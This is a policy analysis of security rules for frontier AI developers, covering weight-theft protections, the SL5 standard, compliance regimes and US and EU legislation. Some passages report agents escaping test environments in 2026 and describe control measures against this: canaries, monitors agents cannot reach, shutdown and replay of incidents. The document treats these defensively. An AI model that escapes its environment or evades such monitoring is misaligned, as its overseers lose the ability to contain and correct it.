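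The programme's legal authority expired in 2023. CISA, the agency that ran it, still could not enforce the standards when Mitch and colleagues wrote two years later, although the chemicals were no less dangerous. Nuclear security rules have a firmer legal basis because the Atomic Energy Act does not expire, but the NRC still depends on Congress for funding. It suspended routine inspections during the government shutdown of October and November 2025, which helps explain why it completed 162 security inspections that year, down from 180 the year before.

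### What audits found elsewhere

Companies that assess themselves often overlook basic failures. The Defense Department at first let contractors certify their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. In 2019, auditors visited a sample of these contractors and found companies that lacked multifactor authentication and protected sensitive information poorly. The department now requires outside assessments for many contracts. Health regulators also relied mainly on self-assessment in their early years and found widespread non-compliance once they began to audit.

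The health regulator then ran short of investigators. Its rules cover more than a million organisations, but its investigative staff fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 and at one point numbered 60, or about one for every 17,000 organisations. Complaints and breaches rose sharply over the same period. In 2024 the health department's inspector general reviewed the regulator and found that its audits were too narrow to show whether electronic records were safe. The regulator also publicly lists every breach that affects more than 500 people, which can embarrass an organisation into improving, but only after the breach has happened.

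Independent checks can fail as well. The payment-card industry sets 12 security requirements for merchants and uses automatic scanners to look for flaws in their systems. When researchers tested the scanners, some did not consistently detect known vulnerabilities, so merchants with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates. A false certificate can be worse than none because banks and customers rely on it.

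A strict regime without enough staff can push people towards less secure products. Federal agencies are supposed to use cloud services that a central programme has approved, with requirements that depend on how much harm a breach would do. Approval took so long that some agencies used unapproved services. If an AI regime combined strict requirements with slow reviews, customers might turn to models from developers the regime doesn't cover.

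Very detailed rules have a mixed record. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the rules for protecting classified information were easy to follow because they left little room for interpretation. Others found such rules too rigid, and a common complaint is that companies complete the checklist and assume they are secure. Small contractors also struggle with the cost, and some give up defence work.

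All these cases are known because someone checked. A regime that never audited anyone would report fewer failures, so the number of reported failures is a poor way to compare regimes. Fines are also a poor measure, because most regulators first give companies a chance to fix a problem and reserve penalties for serious, repeated or wilful violations.

### Britain's tests for banks

The Bank of England has used a scheme called CBEST since 2014 to test how well important financial firms would withstand a real cyberattack. Threat intelligence specialists first work out who would be likely to attack a particular firm, what they would want and how they would proceed. Testers from a private company then use the same methods to attack the firm's live systems. Only a few of the firm's staff know about the test, so it also shows whether the security team notices an intruder. Afterwards the firm agrees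 with its supervisors on what to fix.

Like the NRC's mock attacks, CBEST tests whether defences work rather than whether the paperwork is complete. The main difference is that CBEST tailors the threat to each bank, while the NRC describes a common one for all nuclear power plants. Tailoring makes the test more realistic but the banks harder to compare. The Bank of England publishes common weaknesses without naming the firms, and no firm passes or fails. Because testers work on live systems, they must avoid anything that might interrupt payments, so a real attacker could do more damage.

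### How far the comparison holds for AI

There are far fewer frontier developers than hospitals or defence contractors. If a regulator gave each of the 12 developers in METR's comparison of safety policies the 287 hours a year that nuclear plants used to receive, inspections would take about 3,400 hours a year, roughly the working time of two people. Preparation and specialist tests would multiply that, but the total would still be modest. An AI regulator would find it harder to hire people who understand the systems than to cover all the companies. Mitch and colleagues also expect the small number of developers to allow more direct contact and more closely tailored rules.

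Closer contact can give an industry influence over which threats it has to defend against, as the nuclear industry's objections to certain weapons showed. A few wealthy AI developers with much of the relevant expertise could have even more influence. GAO's remedy would work just as well for AI. One group of officials would assess the attackers, another would hear the developers' views on cost and feasibility, and the final decision-makers would have to explain any difference.

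INPO's kind of peer review is harder to transfer to AI. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, and a reviewer from a rival company could gain valuable algorithmic insights during a single visit. Developers could still exchange accounts of failures, as long as the accounts do not reveal how their models work. But inspectors who enter the training systems would have to be independent of all the developers.

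The speed of AI development causes more trouble. After September 2001, the NRC took 19 months to revise the threat that nuclear plants must defend against. If AI task horizons double every four months, they grow about 27-fold in that time. A test every three years would miss entire generations of models. Ordinary rule-making can be slower still. Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the NRC abandoned a security rule for nuclear materials that it had proposed in December 2007. It would make more sense to test AI developers when they open a new training cluster or reach a capability threshold than on fixed dates. Broad performance standards would help too, but only if someone had a duty to keep the guidance current.

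The theft of a model is also harder to notice than a security failure at a nuclear or chemical plant. If a reactor's defences fail, the failure soon becomes obvious, and a plant can check its stock for missing material. The data regimes are closer to AI in this respect, but a bank can cancel a stolen card number. Because thefts may go unnoticed, AI regulators can't rely on breaches to reveal which developers have weak security, as the health regulator partly does. Penalties after a breach are also less effective, although the prospect of one may still persuade a developer to take more care.

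Mitch and colleagues count foreign competition among the risks of strict requirements for AI, but it matters much less to an American power plant. Money is less of an obstacle for AI developers. In early 2026, Anthropic spent $2 billion on computing every six weeks, as much as the nuclear industry spent on security over about seven years. But a power plant generates as much electricity with 150 guards as with 90, whereas requiring approvals and compartmentalising information slow down AI research. The nuclear industry's experience therefore shows that companies can afford expensive security, but it provides little evidence about whether AI developers can tolerate the delays.

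AI has had no disaster on the scale of the 2003 blackout. Mitch and colleagues noted in 2025 that there was little precedent for security failures at AI companies causing serious harm to society, and although agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, the damage was limited. The grid got binding rules only after a second huge blackout, but nuclear security became much stricter without any attack on a nuclear plant, because the attacks of September 2001 made one easy to imagine. The chemical programme began as a precaution, and Congress let it lapse. An AI regime that starts without a disaster may need permanent legal authority more than most, since there might be little public pressure to renew a temporary one.

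Legal authority matters even if the industry writes the rules. Mitch and colleagues set out four options for AI, ranging from binding law to voluntary cooperation, and argue that even the industry-led regimes for the grid and payment cards depended on government powers. The grid's history supports this argument, but payment cards are a weaker example because card networks can enforce their standard through contracts and refuse to handle a merchant's payments. The AI industry has no equivalent body that could cut off a developer, so a purely private regime would have to rely mostly on reputation.

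Of these practices, realistic testing seems to transfer best to frontier AI. It measures defences against today's attackers, doesn't have to be calibrated against a past disaster, and can reveal weaknesses that would stay hidden if a theft went undetected. The testers would need vetting, like embedded evaluators, and the card industry's experience with scanners showed that someone would also have to check their skill. A regulator could test that skill by planting known flaws in a copy of a developer's systems and counting how many the testers find.

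## Setting a common baseline and holding developers to it

A tester can judge a developer's defences only against an agreed standard, and frontier developers do not yet share one. A security baseline would set the minimum protections that every covered developer must have. Its designers must decide what to require and how to make developers comply. By the end of November 2026, engineers had drafted a detailed standard for the highest security level, and American agencies had published guidance on agents that exceed their limits. But no American law required a frontier developer to reach a particular level of security.

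### Three ways to write the same requirement

A prescriptive rule specifies the protection a developer must install, while an outcome-based rule specifies the result and leaves the method open. A risk-tiered rule raises the requirement as models become more dangerous. The table applies each style to the same aim of stopping anyone from copying a model's weights off the machines that hold them. The wording and numbers in these examples are invented.

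| Style | Requirement | What an inspector checks | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Hardware must stop more than 1 gigabyte of data a day from leaving the machines that hold the weights | The hardware and its settings | The number goes out of date |
| Outcome-based | A skilled outside team with $1 million and three months must be unable to remove the weights | The result of a mock attack | Real attackers are better than the test team |
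| Risk-tiered | A model that substantially speeds up AI research needs SL3, and one that can automate it needs SL4 | The model's abilities, then its defences | Testers underestimate the model |

The limit of one gigabyte a day is easy to inspect. If the weights fill 2 terabytes, a thief would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to copy them through the permitted link, unless he could compress them. A gigabyte holds about 165 million words, which might be plenty for people using the model, but a developer whose agents do much of its research could soon need ten times as much. Raising the limit to 10 gigabytes a day would cut the thief's time to 200 days, so a regulator would have to reconsider the limit whenever developers changed how they used their models.

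Outcome-based rules go out of date more slowly, but loose wording can make them almost impossible to fail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic policy that required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic listed the attackers it had in mind but judged for itself what "highly protected" meant. The paper scored Anthropic 10% for setting measurable targets for its protections. A regulator could make such a rule firmer by defining the attacker's resources and choosing the testers.

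*From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, places security requirements roughly midway between broad principles and detailed rules. It suggests that regulators use the national security community's expertise to write them. One workable approach would be for the law to set the required outcome and the risk tiers, and for a technical body to maintain a list of accepted methods. Developers could use other methods that passed the same test.

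Someone would still have to keep the list current, which the government failed to do for chemical plants. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants NIST to write measurable, risk-based standards and update them regularly, according to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026). That could be hard, judging by NIST's recent work. In August 2025 it published a concept paper on adapting its general security controls to AI systems, and in February 2026 it was still collecting comments on an outline for one part. NIST also does not require anyone to use the adapted controls.

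### The SL5 Standard

The most detailed proposal, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describes the parts of SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) call it version 0.1 and expect to revise it significantly. They wrote it as a supplement to a NIST catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use, so that these organisations can see what SL5 would add.

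The SL5 Task Force, which produced the draft, has grown to include about 100 engineers and security specialists from developers, government and data-centre companies. They do the technical work, and a separate group of security executives advises them. Contributors acknowledged in the draft include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

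Under the draft, a developer would train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, "weight enclaves" would hold the weights and as little software as possible. Each enclave would occupy a single site, and hardware would limit how much data could leave, so that a thief who defeated every other defence still could not remove the weights. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. These limits could rule out training one model across several sites, because the machines have to exchange so much data. Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest that the sites could instead exchange updates once a day on physical media.

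The buildings would follow American rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. These rules prohibit wireless devices and nearly all windows, and require shielding against stray radio signals. Entrances would have two sets of interlocking doors to stop anyone from following an employee inside. The AI chips would have to keep data encrypted everywhere outside the chip and block access even from the computer that houses them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because they rely partly on the computer's main processor, and chip makers do not design commercial chips to resist physical attack. New security features take years to develop, so AI developers would have to negotiate with chip makers long before the features were needed.

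Staff would fall into five sensitivity levels, with more vetting and monitoring at each higher level. Certain operations on the weights would need two authorised people. The developer would keep outside data in a separate area until it had screened the data for hidden attacks on its models. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

They also want to preserve the speed of research, so the strictest rules apply only inside enclaves, which are kept small. There, only tested and cryptographically signed code may run, and nobody may program interactively. On the rest of the isolated network, AI models can write and run experiments in confined environments without a full human review of the code. A researcher testing an idea on a small model might notice little difference, but one studying a large model's internal workings would have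 to wait for each new piece of code to pass the checks.

The rules on physical access may be harder to reconcile with that aim. Staff could use the isolated network only from restricted zones, and anyone there who lacked the highest sensitivity level would need a continuous escort. Taken literally, a developer must either vet nearly all its researchers to the highest level or pay someone to accompany them. Only trials at a working developer could show how much research time it would lose.

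The draft would need other changes to serve as a binding baseline. It lets a developer decide which of its models need SL5, and lets the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager approve the buildings. A regulator would want an outsider to make both decisions. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt whether a private company can vet staff well enough to stop the most capable states. If it can't, companies could not fully comply without government help.

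SL5 is too demanding to be anyone's minimum today. The SL5 task force hopes to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029, and to let developers activate it within six months of deciding to. The task force mainly intends SL5 for developers close to fully automating AI research, which OpenAI expects to achieve by 2028. Unless something changes, developers will probably automate their research before they reach SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

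A baseline could require developers to be ready for SL5, for example by choosing suitable buildings, ordering the right chips and vetting a core group of staff. They would then have to start activating the full protections early, because activation takes six months and their models would keep improving during that time.

### The ten practices for training and testing agents

Version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard includes no measures specifically for misaligned AI. The October 2026 practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA partly fill that gap. They apply mainly to organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's CAISI wrote the practices with the NSA and CISA, drawing on its experience of testing models, and members of an industry consortium commented on them.

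Of the ten practices the National Law Review describes, the first two cover preparation. Developers should give agents as little access as possible, use disposable computing environments, and route any outside connection through a monitored gateway. They should expect agents to find configuration errors frequently. They should also practise their response and assess the risk before each run or group of runs. The next two cover monitoring. Developers should watch the model, its software and the network, and plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has left its boundaries. Agents must not be able to reach the monitors or the logs.

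If an agent exceeds its limits, the developer should preserve the evidence, shut the agent down and pause similar ones. It should not rely on the same family of models to verify what happened. Before restarting, it should rebuild the environment and replay the incident to confirm that the new controls would have caught it. The last three practices cover informing those affected, the government and the public. Developers should also recover in ways that do not train the model to repeat the behaviour or hide it better.

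Several of these steps would have helped in 2026. Anthropic's test partner left an internet connection open by mistake, and a monitored gateway might have limited the consequences. Replaying an incident is also a good requirement for a baseline, because an inspector can see whether the new controls work. But the agencies do not specify how quickly a developer must detect an escaped agent or how often its monitors may miss one, so two developers could both claim to follow the practices while having very different defences.

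The practices are voluntary, but the lawyers writing for the National Law Review expect courts to use them to judge whether a developer acted reasonably. A court might soon face that question because California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The practices would be a weaker standard for judging events before October, when the agencies published them.

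### Europe's security duty

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the models and the infrastructure they run on. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. A company that signs the code must state which attackers its security should stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state, and choose protections to match. The code suggests measures such as encrypting unreleased weights and keeping a register of every device that holds them, but allows alternatives that achieve the same objectives.

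This leaves a company a lot of freedom to set its own target. The target still has to be "adequate", and from August 2026 the European Commission could fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue under the Act. Meta declined to sign the code, but the Act applies to it anyway. The duty covers American companies that sell in Europe, so it also reduces what any of them could gain by neglecting security. However, it applies only when a company places a model on the European market, so it may not cover a model that the company uses only internally.

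### RAND's four ways to hold developers to a baseline

Mitch and colleagues propose three compliance regimes and a looser fourth option. Their ratings are judgements based on case studies and interviews. They scored each option on how well it minimises the burden on industry. The table shows these scores as the size of the burden instead.

| Option | Who runs it | Main checks | Strongest sanction | Security | Compliance | Burden |
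|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new Commerce Department institute, under a new law | Inspections, government penetration tests, whistleblowers | Suspension of operations | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | The agency that manages federal purchasing | Outside audits, automatic scans | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | An industry consortium | Outside audits, automatic scans | Loss of certificate | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
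| Voluntary collaboration | Developers and agencies together | None in common | None | Low | Low | Low |

Only government-enforced standards would remove the penalty for acting alone among all covered developers, because no domestic rival could gain customers by skipping a protection. The burden column therefore might overstate how heavy this option would feel to a careful developer, since its competitors would have to pay the same cost. Foreign rivals would still escape the rule. Covered developers could also still save money by doing less than it required, so the government would need real inspections.

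Federal authorisation rewards secure developers with government contracts but lets others ignore the requirements. It removes the penalty only if those contracts are worth more than the business a developer loses elsewhere. According to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to quickly bring commercial AI into military and intelligence work. Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every four days in early 2026. Federal sales may have grown since, and approval may also impress private customers, but government contracts alone probably can't persuade a leading developer to accept a long delay.

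Industry certification would remove the competitive penalty for spending on security only while every close competitor took part. A developer that left could save money and launch sooner, and the remaining members would again have reason to fear falling behind. Certification might last longer if large customers, cloud providers or insurers insisted on it. Audits and automatic scans are also weak protection against attacks by states, and the payment card industry's scanners missed known flaws.

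Voluntary collaboration lowers the cost of security but doesn't remove the competitive penalty for spending on it. It could still help developers that already want to do more, for instance by giving them access to government vetting. It might also help developers that underestimate the threat to see it more accurately. But the earlier example, in which developers shared tools but had no common rule, suggests that collaboration may not be enough when the obstacle is competition.

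### Small developers and agreements between rivals

Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could keep small companies out of the market. Most proposals deal with this by covering only the largest developers. Anthropic's federal framework would cover a company training very large models only if it earned more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

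Revenue thresholds are a poor guide to the risk of theft. A start-up with an unreleased frontier model might earn nothing, yet its model could be as valuable to a thief as a large company's. If the rule exempted the start-up, it could become the least protected target. Anthropic's alternative test, based on research spending, would cover some of these companies. A better rule would cover any developer whose model passed a capability or computing threshold, with shared tools to help smaller developers comply. Companies far from the frontier would still be exempt.

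Agreements between developers must also comply with antitrust law, which forbids competitors from unreasonably restraining trade. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Developers could make a similar case for an open technical standard that anyone can adopt. An agreement to delay new models is harder to defend because it limits what customers can buy. An agreement to deny chips or cloud services to a competitor without a certificate is also harder to defend. A law avoids most of this difficulty because companies can obey it without making agreements with each other.

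### What already applies in the United States

| Instrument | Status at the end of November 2026 | Whom it binds | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers | Published safety frameworks and reports of critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Published safety plans and incident reports |
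| Illinois's audit law | Audits begin in 2028 | Frontier developers | A yearly independent audit |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force since June 2026 | Federal agencies | A voluntary scheme for testing models |
| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026 | Nobody legally | Internal controls and outside auditors |
| The ten practices | Published in October 2026 | Nobody legally | Preparation for control incidents |

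California's law comes closest to a security requirement. Developers must describe in their published frameworks how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering, but the law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer with modest protections could comply by describing them honestly. Publication may still help, because it lets customers and investors compare developers and lets regulators check their claims. *United States*, Tam's survey of the new rules, notes that the federal government has largely preferred voluntary, industry-led measures. Connecticut has passed a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal reporting of risks.

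Executive Order 14409 set up a classified process for identifying models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before any other partner receives it. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains that the order explicitly rules out its use to justify mandatory licensing or approval. The tests measure what a model can do to other people's computers, not how well the developer guards the model. But the government could later use the same classification to decide which models need stronger protection.

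That would require more openness. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News released *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the framework "de facto" licensing and notes that the public does not know which models it covers. If developers feel unable to refuse, they may bear many of the costs of regulation without public rules that apply equally to their rivals.

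The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that no outside expert can catch a mistake, because the director of the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, carry out the assessments, while government agencies still make the final decision. A security baseline could use the same arrangement, because these centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances.

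Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord, which has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor can help a board that wants accurate information, but without a common standard, an audit might confirm only that a company follows its own rules.

### Who should write and check the rules

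Frontier developers helped write the SL5 Standard, and Anthropic has drafted a federal bill. Developers' engineers understand the systems better than almost anyone, so excluding them would produce worse rules. But developers have an interest in requirements that they already meet, or that a new competitor would struggle to afford. A coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Senate leaders in September to make sure that the government, not AI companies, sets binding standards. Its members include Consumer Reports and Public Citizen.

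Government control has risks of its own. Fist, Khan and colleagues set five tests for new policies in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Two are relevant to a security baseline, which should not systematically disadvantage more cautious developers or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. A mandatory standard could easily pass the first test. Passing the second would depend on limits to the regulator's powers and on whether developers could challenge its decisions in court.

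Auditors can also become too close to the companies they check. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors want to keep working with developers and so are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with them. A panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom has recommended that California license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence. It also suggested that the state consider choosing the auditor for each evaluation. That would weaken a developer's influence, although few people are qualified to do the work and many of them will have worked for a developer.

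The same panel recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent checks throughout training, development and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The proposals are not binding and need legislation, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Two laws Newsom has already signed would set up a framework for independent auditors and a public register of them, so part of the system for checking developers could be in place before the standards are.

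### Federal proposals

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which names no author, contains the clearest plan for matching security to risk. Within six months, NIST, the national laboratories and several security and health agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would be modelled on how the government already classifies nuclear hazards and dangerous pathogens. Six months would be very little time for so many agencies to agree. Federal examiners based inside the leading companies would check whether the safeguards matched the risk and protected the models from theft. They would be present while models were being built, so they could find weaknesses before a model went on sale.

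Most bills in Congress address theft less directly. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before releasing them. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The deadline protects developers from indefinite delay, but a thief may have had months to steal a model by the time it is ready for release.

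The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. The bill would cover only systems offered to outsiders and incidents outside structured tests. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began during a test of an unreleased model. The ordinary penalty would be up to $2 million a day, about 4% of what Anthropic spent each day on computing and infrastructure in early 2026. The maximum penalty for defying an emergency order would be ten times as high, which a developer would find harder to ignore.

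Anthropic's draft bill would require safety plans and regular reviews by outside evaluators. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Weak protection of the model's weights would not by itself be grounds for blocking it. Amodei's later outline goes further by requiring risk assessments before a developer trains an advanced model or uses it internally, Common Dreams reports.

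OpenAI's October blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, calls on governments to spread the duty more widely by requiring developers, users, companies that run models for others and businesses that build on those models to secure the systems they control. Including the companies that run models makes sense after the breaches at Fireworks AI, since a copy of the weights on a supplier's servers is as useful to a thief as the original. Chatbot users need much lighter duties than companies that hold the weights.

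These proposals also differ on state law. Anthropic's bill would override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would originally have barred states from adding duties in the same areas, but one of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people better. A single national rule is cheaper to follow than 50 state rules. But if it were weak and prevented states from doing more, developers could face lower requirements than they do now.

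Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, call for presidential action instead. They argue that the federal government must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to private business decisions. A president can direct agencies much faster than Congress can pass a law. But the next president can reverse those directives, which gives companies less reason to invest in buildings and chips that will take years to deliver.

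A binding baseline would need broad support in Congress. Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Even if they all supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed it, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 40 in the House. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan interest but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

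Wiblin thinks that protecting model weights could attract enough votes from both parties, because nobody in Congress wants China to steal them. He considers it entirely possible that such theft is already happening, though he cites no confirmed case. He suggests requiring developers to secure their weights before they train more powerful models. This would protect models when they are most valuable to a thief, but if Congress demanded SL5 immediately, developers might be unable to train those models for years. A law could avoid that by requiring SL3 first, setting a date for SL4 and making developers prepare for SL5 in the meantime.

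## What government and industry could build and share

Developers can meet a legal deadline for SL4 only if suitable chips, buildings and vetting procedures exist by then. No company can supply all of these alone. A developer cannot read classified reports on the spies targeting it or search government records on a job applicant, and even a large customer may wait years for a chip maker to redesign a product. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study of model weights, published the fullest design for a shared programme in 2025 with the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

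He wants two White House offices, the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, to coordinate the work over two to three years, though agencies could start on any part without waiting for them. He names lead agencies but does not give a schedule or a test of success for each item, so the last two columns of the table are rough judgements.

| Work | What a company lacks | Who might lead | First useful results | Sign of success |
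|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer software | Government methods for checking code; a reason to repair software that everyone shares | NSA, CISA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | 1 year | Testers need longer to find a serious flaw |
| Safer chips | Restricted designs that resist tampering | DARPA and the National Science Foundation, with chip makers | 3 to 5 years | A laboratory that has the chip in its hands cannot read the weights |
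| Supply-chain map | A view of its suppliers' suppliers | Commerce Department | 1 year | Developers can trace critical parts to a factory |
| Secure data centres | Protected sites and counterintelligence support | Pentagon or Energy Department | 2 to 3 years for a pilot | The pilot runs a frontier model at a tolerable cost and withstands attack tests |
| Threat intelligence | Classified sources | One liaison agency | Months | Developers change their defences because of a warning |
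| Attack testing | Attackers with a state's tools and patience | NSA, Cyber Command and CIA | Months | Security teams notice intruders sooner |
| Staff vetting | Government records and investigators | CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | 1 year, or longer if it needs a new law | Checks take weeks, and people can correct mistakes |

### Code, chips and suppliers

A leading developer's software can run to billions of lines, far more than its engineers could read. Nevo wants the NSA and CISA to share techniques for checking compiled programs as well as source code, so that a developer could inspect products that suppliers deliver without the source. DARPA already has a programme for translating old C code into Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors that intruders exploit. Nevo would build on that programme and also fund formal verification, which proves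 mathematically that a program always behaves as specified. Proofs become harder as programs grow, so a good place to start would be a small program with an important job, such as the one that decides what may leave a weight enclave.

Developers need less help with software than with anything else on the list. They employ thousands of engineers, and Cisco's plan to have two people rewrite nearly all its old code suggests that AI is making this work much cheaper. Public agencies can help most by repairing the open-source components that all developers use, because no developer wants to maintain them alone.

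The government has chip security technology that developers can't buy. It knows how to make electronics resist tampering and how to limit the signals they give off, but has kept some of these methods secret. Nevo proposes that agencies license or release them and that CISA or CAISSI run laboratories where specialists try to break into AI hardware. Once a method is common in commercial products, foreign engineers can learn it by taking them apart, so agencies would have to decide for each method whether protecting AI models is worth that exposure.

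Nevo wants new research to go beyond laboratory demonstrations and reach at least Technology Readiness Level 5, the stage at which the parts work together in a realistic setting. Someone would then have to standardise the results. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 protections in RAND's levels SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards and guidance, and found no detailed standard for several important ones, including monitoring how people and programs interact with the weights and regularly testing whether weights can be smuggled out. A developer can still adopt these measures, but it has no agreed way to tell whether it has implemented them well.

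Mitch and colleagues suggest building prototypes first. One would be a tamper-resistant module large enough to hold a frontier model's weights, perhaps for the Pentagon, which needs large-scale secure computing anyway. Another would test confidential computing across a very large number of chips. When they wrote in 2025, some AI chips already offered this feature, but nobody had used it at the scale frontier training requires.

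The Commerce Department would trace AI hardware and software from manufacture to installation, including shipping routes, because someone could tamper with parts in transit. The department could notice when several developers depend on the same factory, which a single developer can't see from its own orders. Nevo also suggests a list of trusted suppliers and a reserve of critical components modelled on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. The reserve would suit slower-changing parts better than AI chips, which, unlike oil, become outdated within a few years.

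### From a study to a secure data centre

Nevo knows of no facility that can make full use of a frontier model and also defend it against a top-priority operation by a leading state. As the first of three steps towards building one, he proposes that CAISSI, the Pentagon and the Energy Department study whether it is feasible. They would look for existing sites to convert, write detailed construction requirements, and work out what legal powers the project needs and who would run it.

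The Pentagon or the Energy Department would then pay for small pilot sites that can run finished models (inference) but not pretrain new ones. Inference is the easier case because the software changes less often than in research, and the outputs are tiny compared with the weights, so a strict limit on outgoing data does little harm. The pilots would let engineers test SL5 protections one at a time and give staff practice. Meanwhile, the sites would stay in use by doing sensitive work for government clients. They could also house a model in an emergency if it turned out to be dangerous or strategically important after training.

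A successful pilot would not show that anyone can train a frontier model under SL5, because training connects huge numbers of chips and researchers keep changing the code. Agencies could learn something about this by adding a small training run to the pilot, even with a model far from the frontier.

The third step is to build one or more full-scale facilities, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the buildings, and public-private partnerships would operate them, much as contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories. Only people who had been vetted and were needed for the work could enter. AI developers, chip makers, cloud companies and specialist builders would take part.

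The timetable is uncertain. Gekker and colleagues estimate that developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and active help from the national security community. Nevo is a senior author of that paper, so his earlier estimate of two to three years may differ because it defined the task differently. Developing the tools could take less time than putting all of them into a working facility. If the study took one year, the pilot two and construction three, the facility would open after six years. Starting construction during the pilot might save a year or two but could leave the builders with expensive mistakes to correct.

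Agencies could reduce that risk by starting early on the land, power connections, thick walls and guarded entrances, which change slowly and do not depend much on which chips go inside. They could then choose the computing equipment, which changes quickly, near the end.

Someone would also have to decide which developers may use the site. Putting several companies' models in one place gives the guards fewer buildings to protect, but one intruder might reach every model. Giving each company its own hall, network and encryption keys would limit the damage and stop rivals from learning each other's methods.

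### Switching protections on in time

Nobody knows exactly when AI models will need protection against the most capable states, so Nevo, like the SL5 Task Force, recommends making that protection available as an option. Developers or agencies could adopt the new tools later, voluntarily or because a law required it. Until then, the programme would not in itself slow AI progress.

That is largely true, because a protection that is switched off does not make anyone wait for an approval or work on an isolated network. Preparing it does take up security engineers' time, and Anthropic's reassignment of staff in late 2026 shows that even a rich developer has few to spare. But a public programme could do much of the preparation for all developers at once.

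The earlier lead-time calculation, run backwards, shows when a developer would have to start switching the protections on. If activation takes A months and task horizons double every D months, the developer has to begin when horizons reach this fraction of the length at which it needs the protection:

2^(−A/D)

If SL5 can be activated in six months, as the SL5 Task Force hopes, and the length of tasks models can handle doubles every four months, a developer would have to begin when models can handle tasks 35% as long as those that make SL5 necessary. Without preparation, if the work took two years, the developer would have to begin at less than 2%. At 35%, the danger is one generation of models away and managers can judge it from systems they already have, whereas at 2% they would have to spend heavily based on a forecast. This is the best argument for optionality, and it also holds if the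 doubling time is seven months, which gives figures of 55% and 9%.

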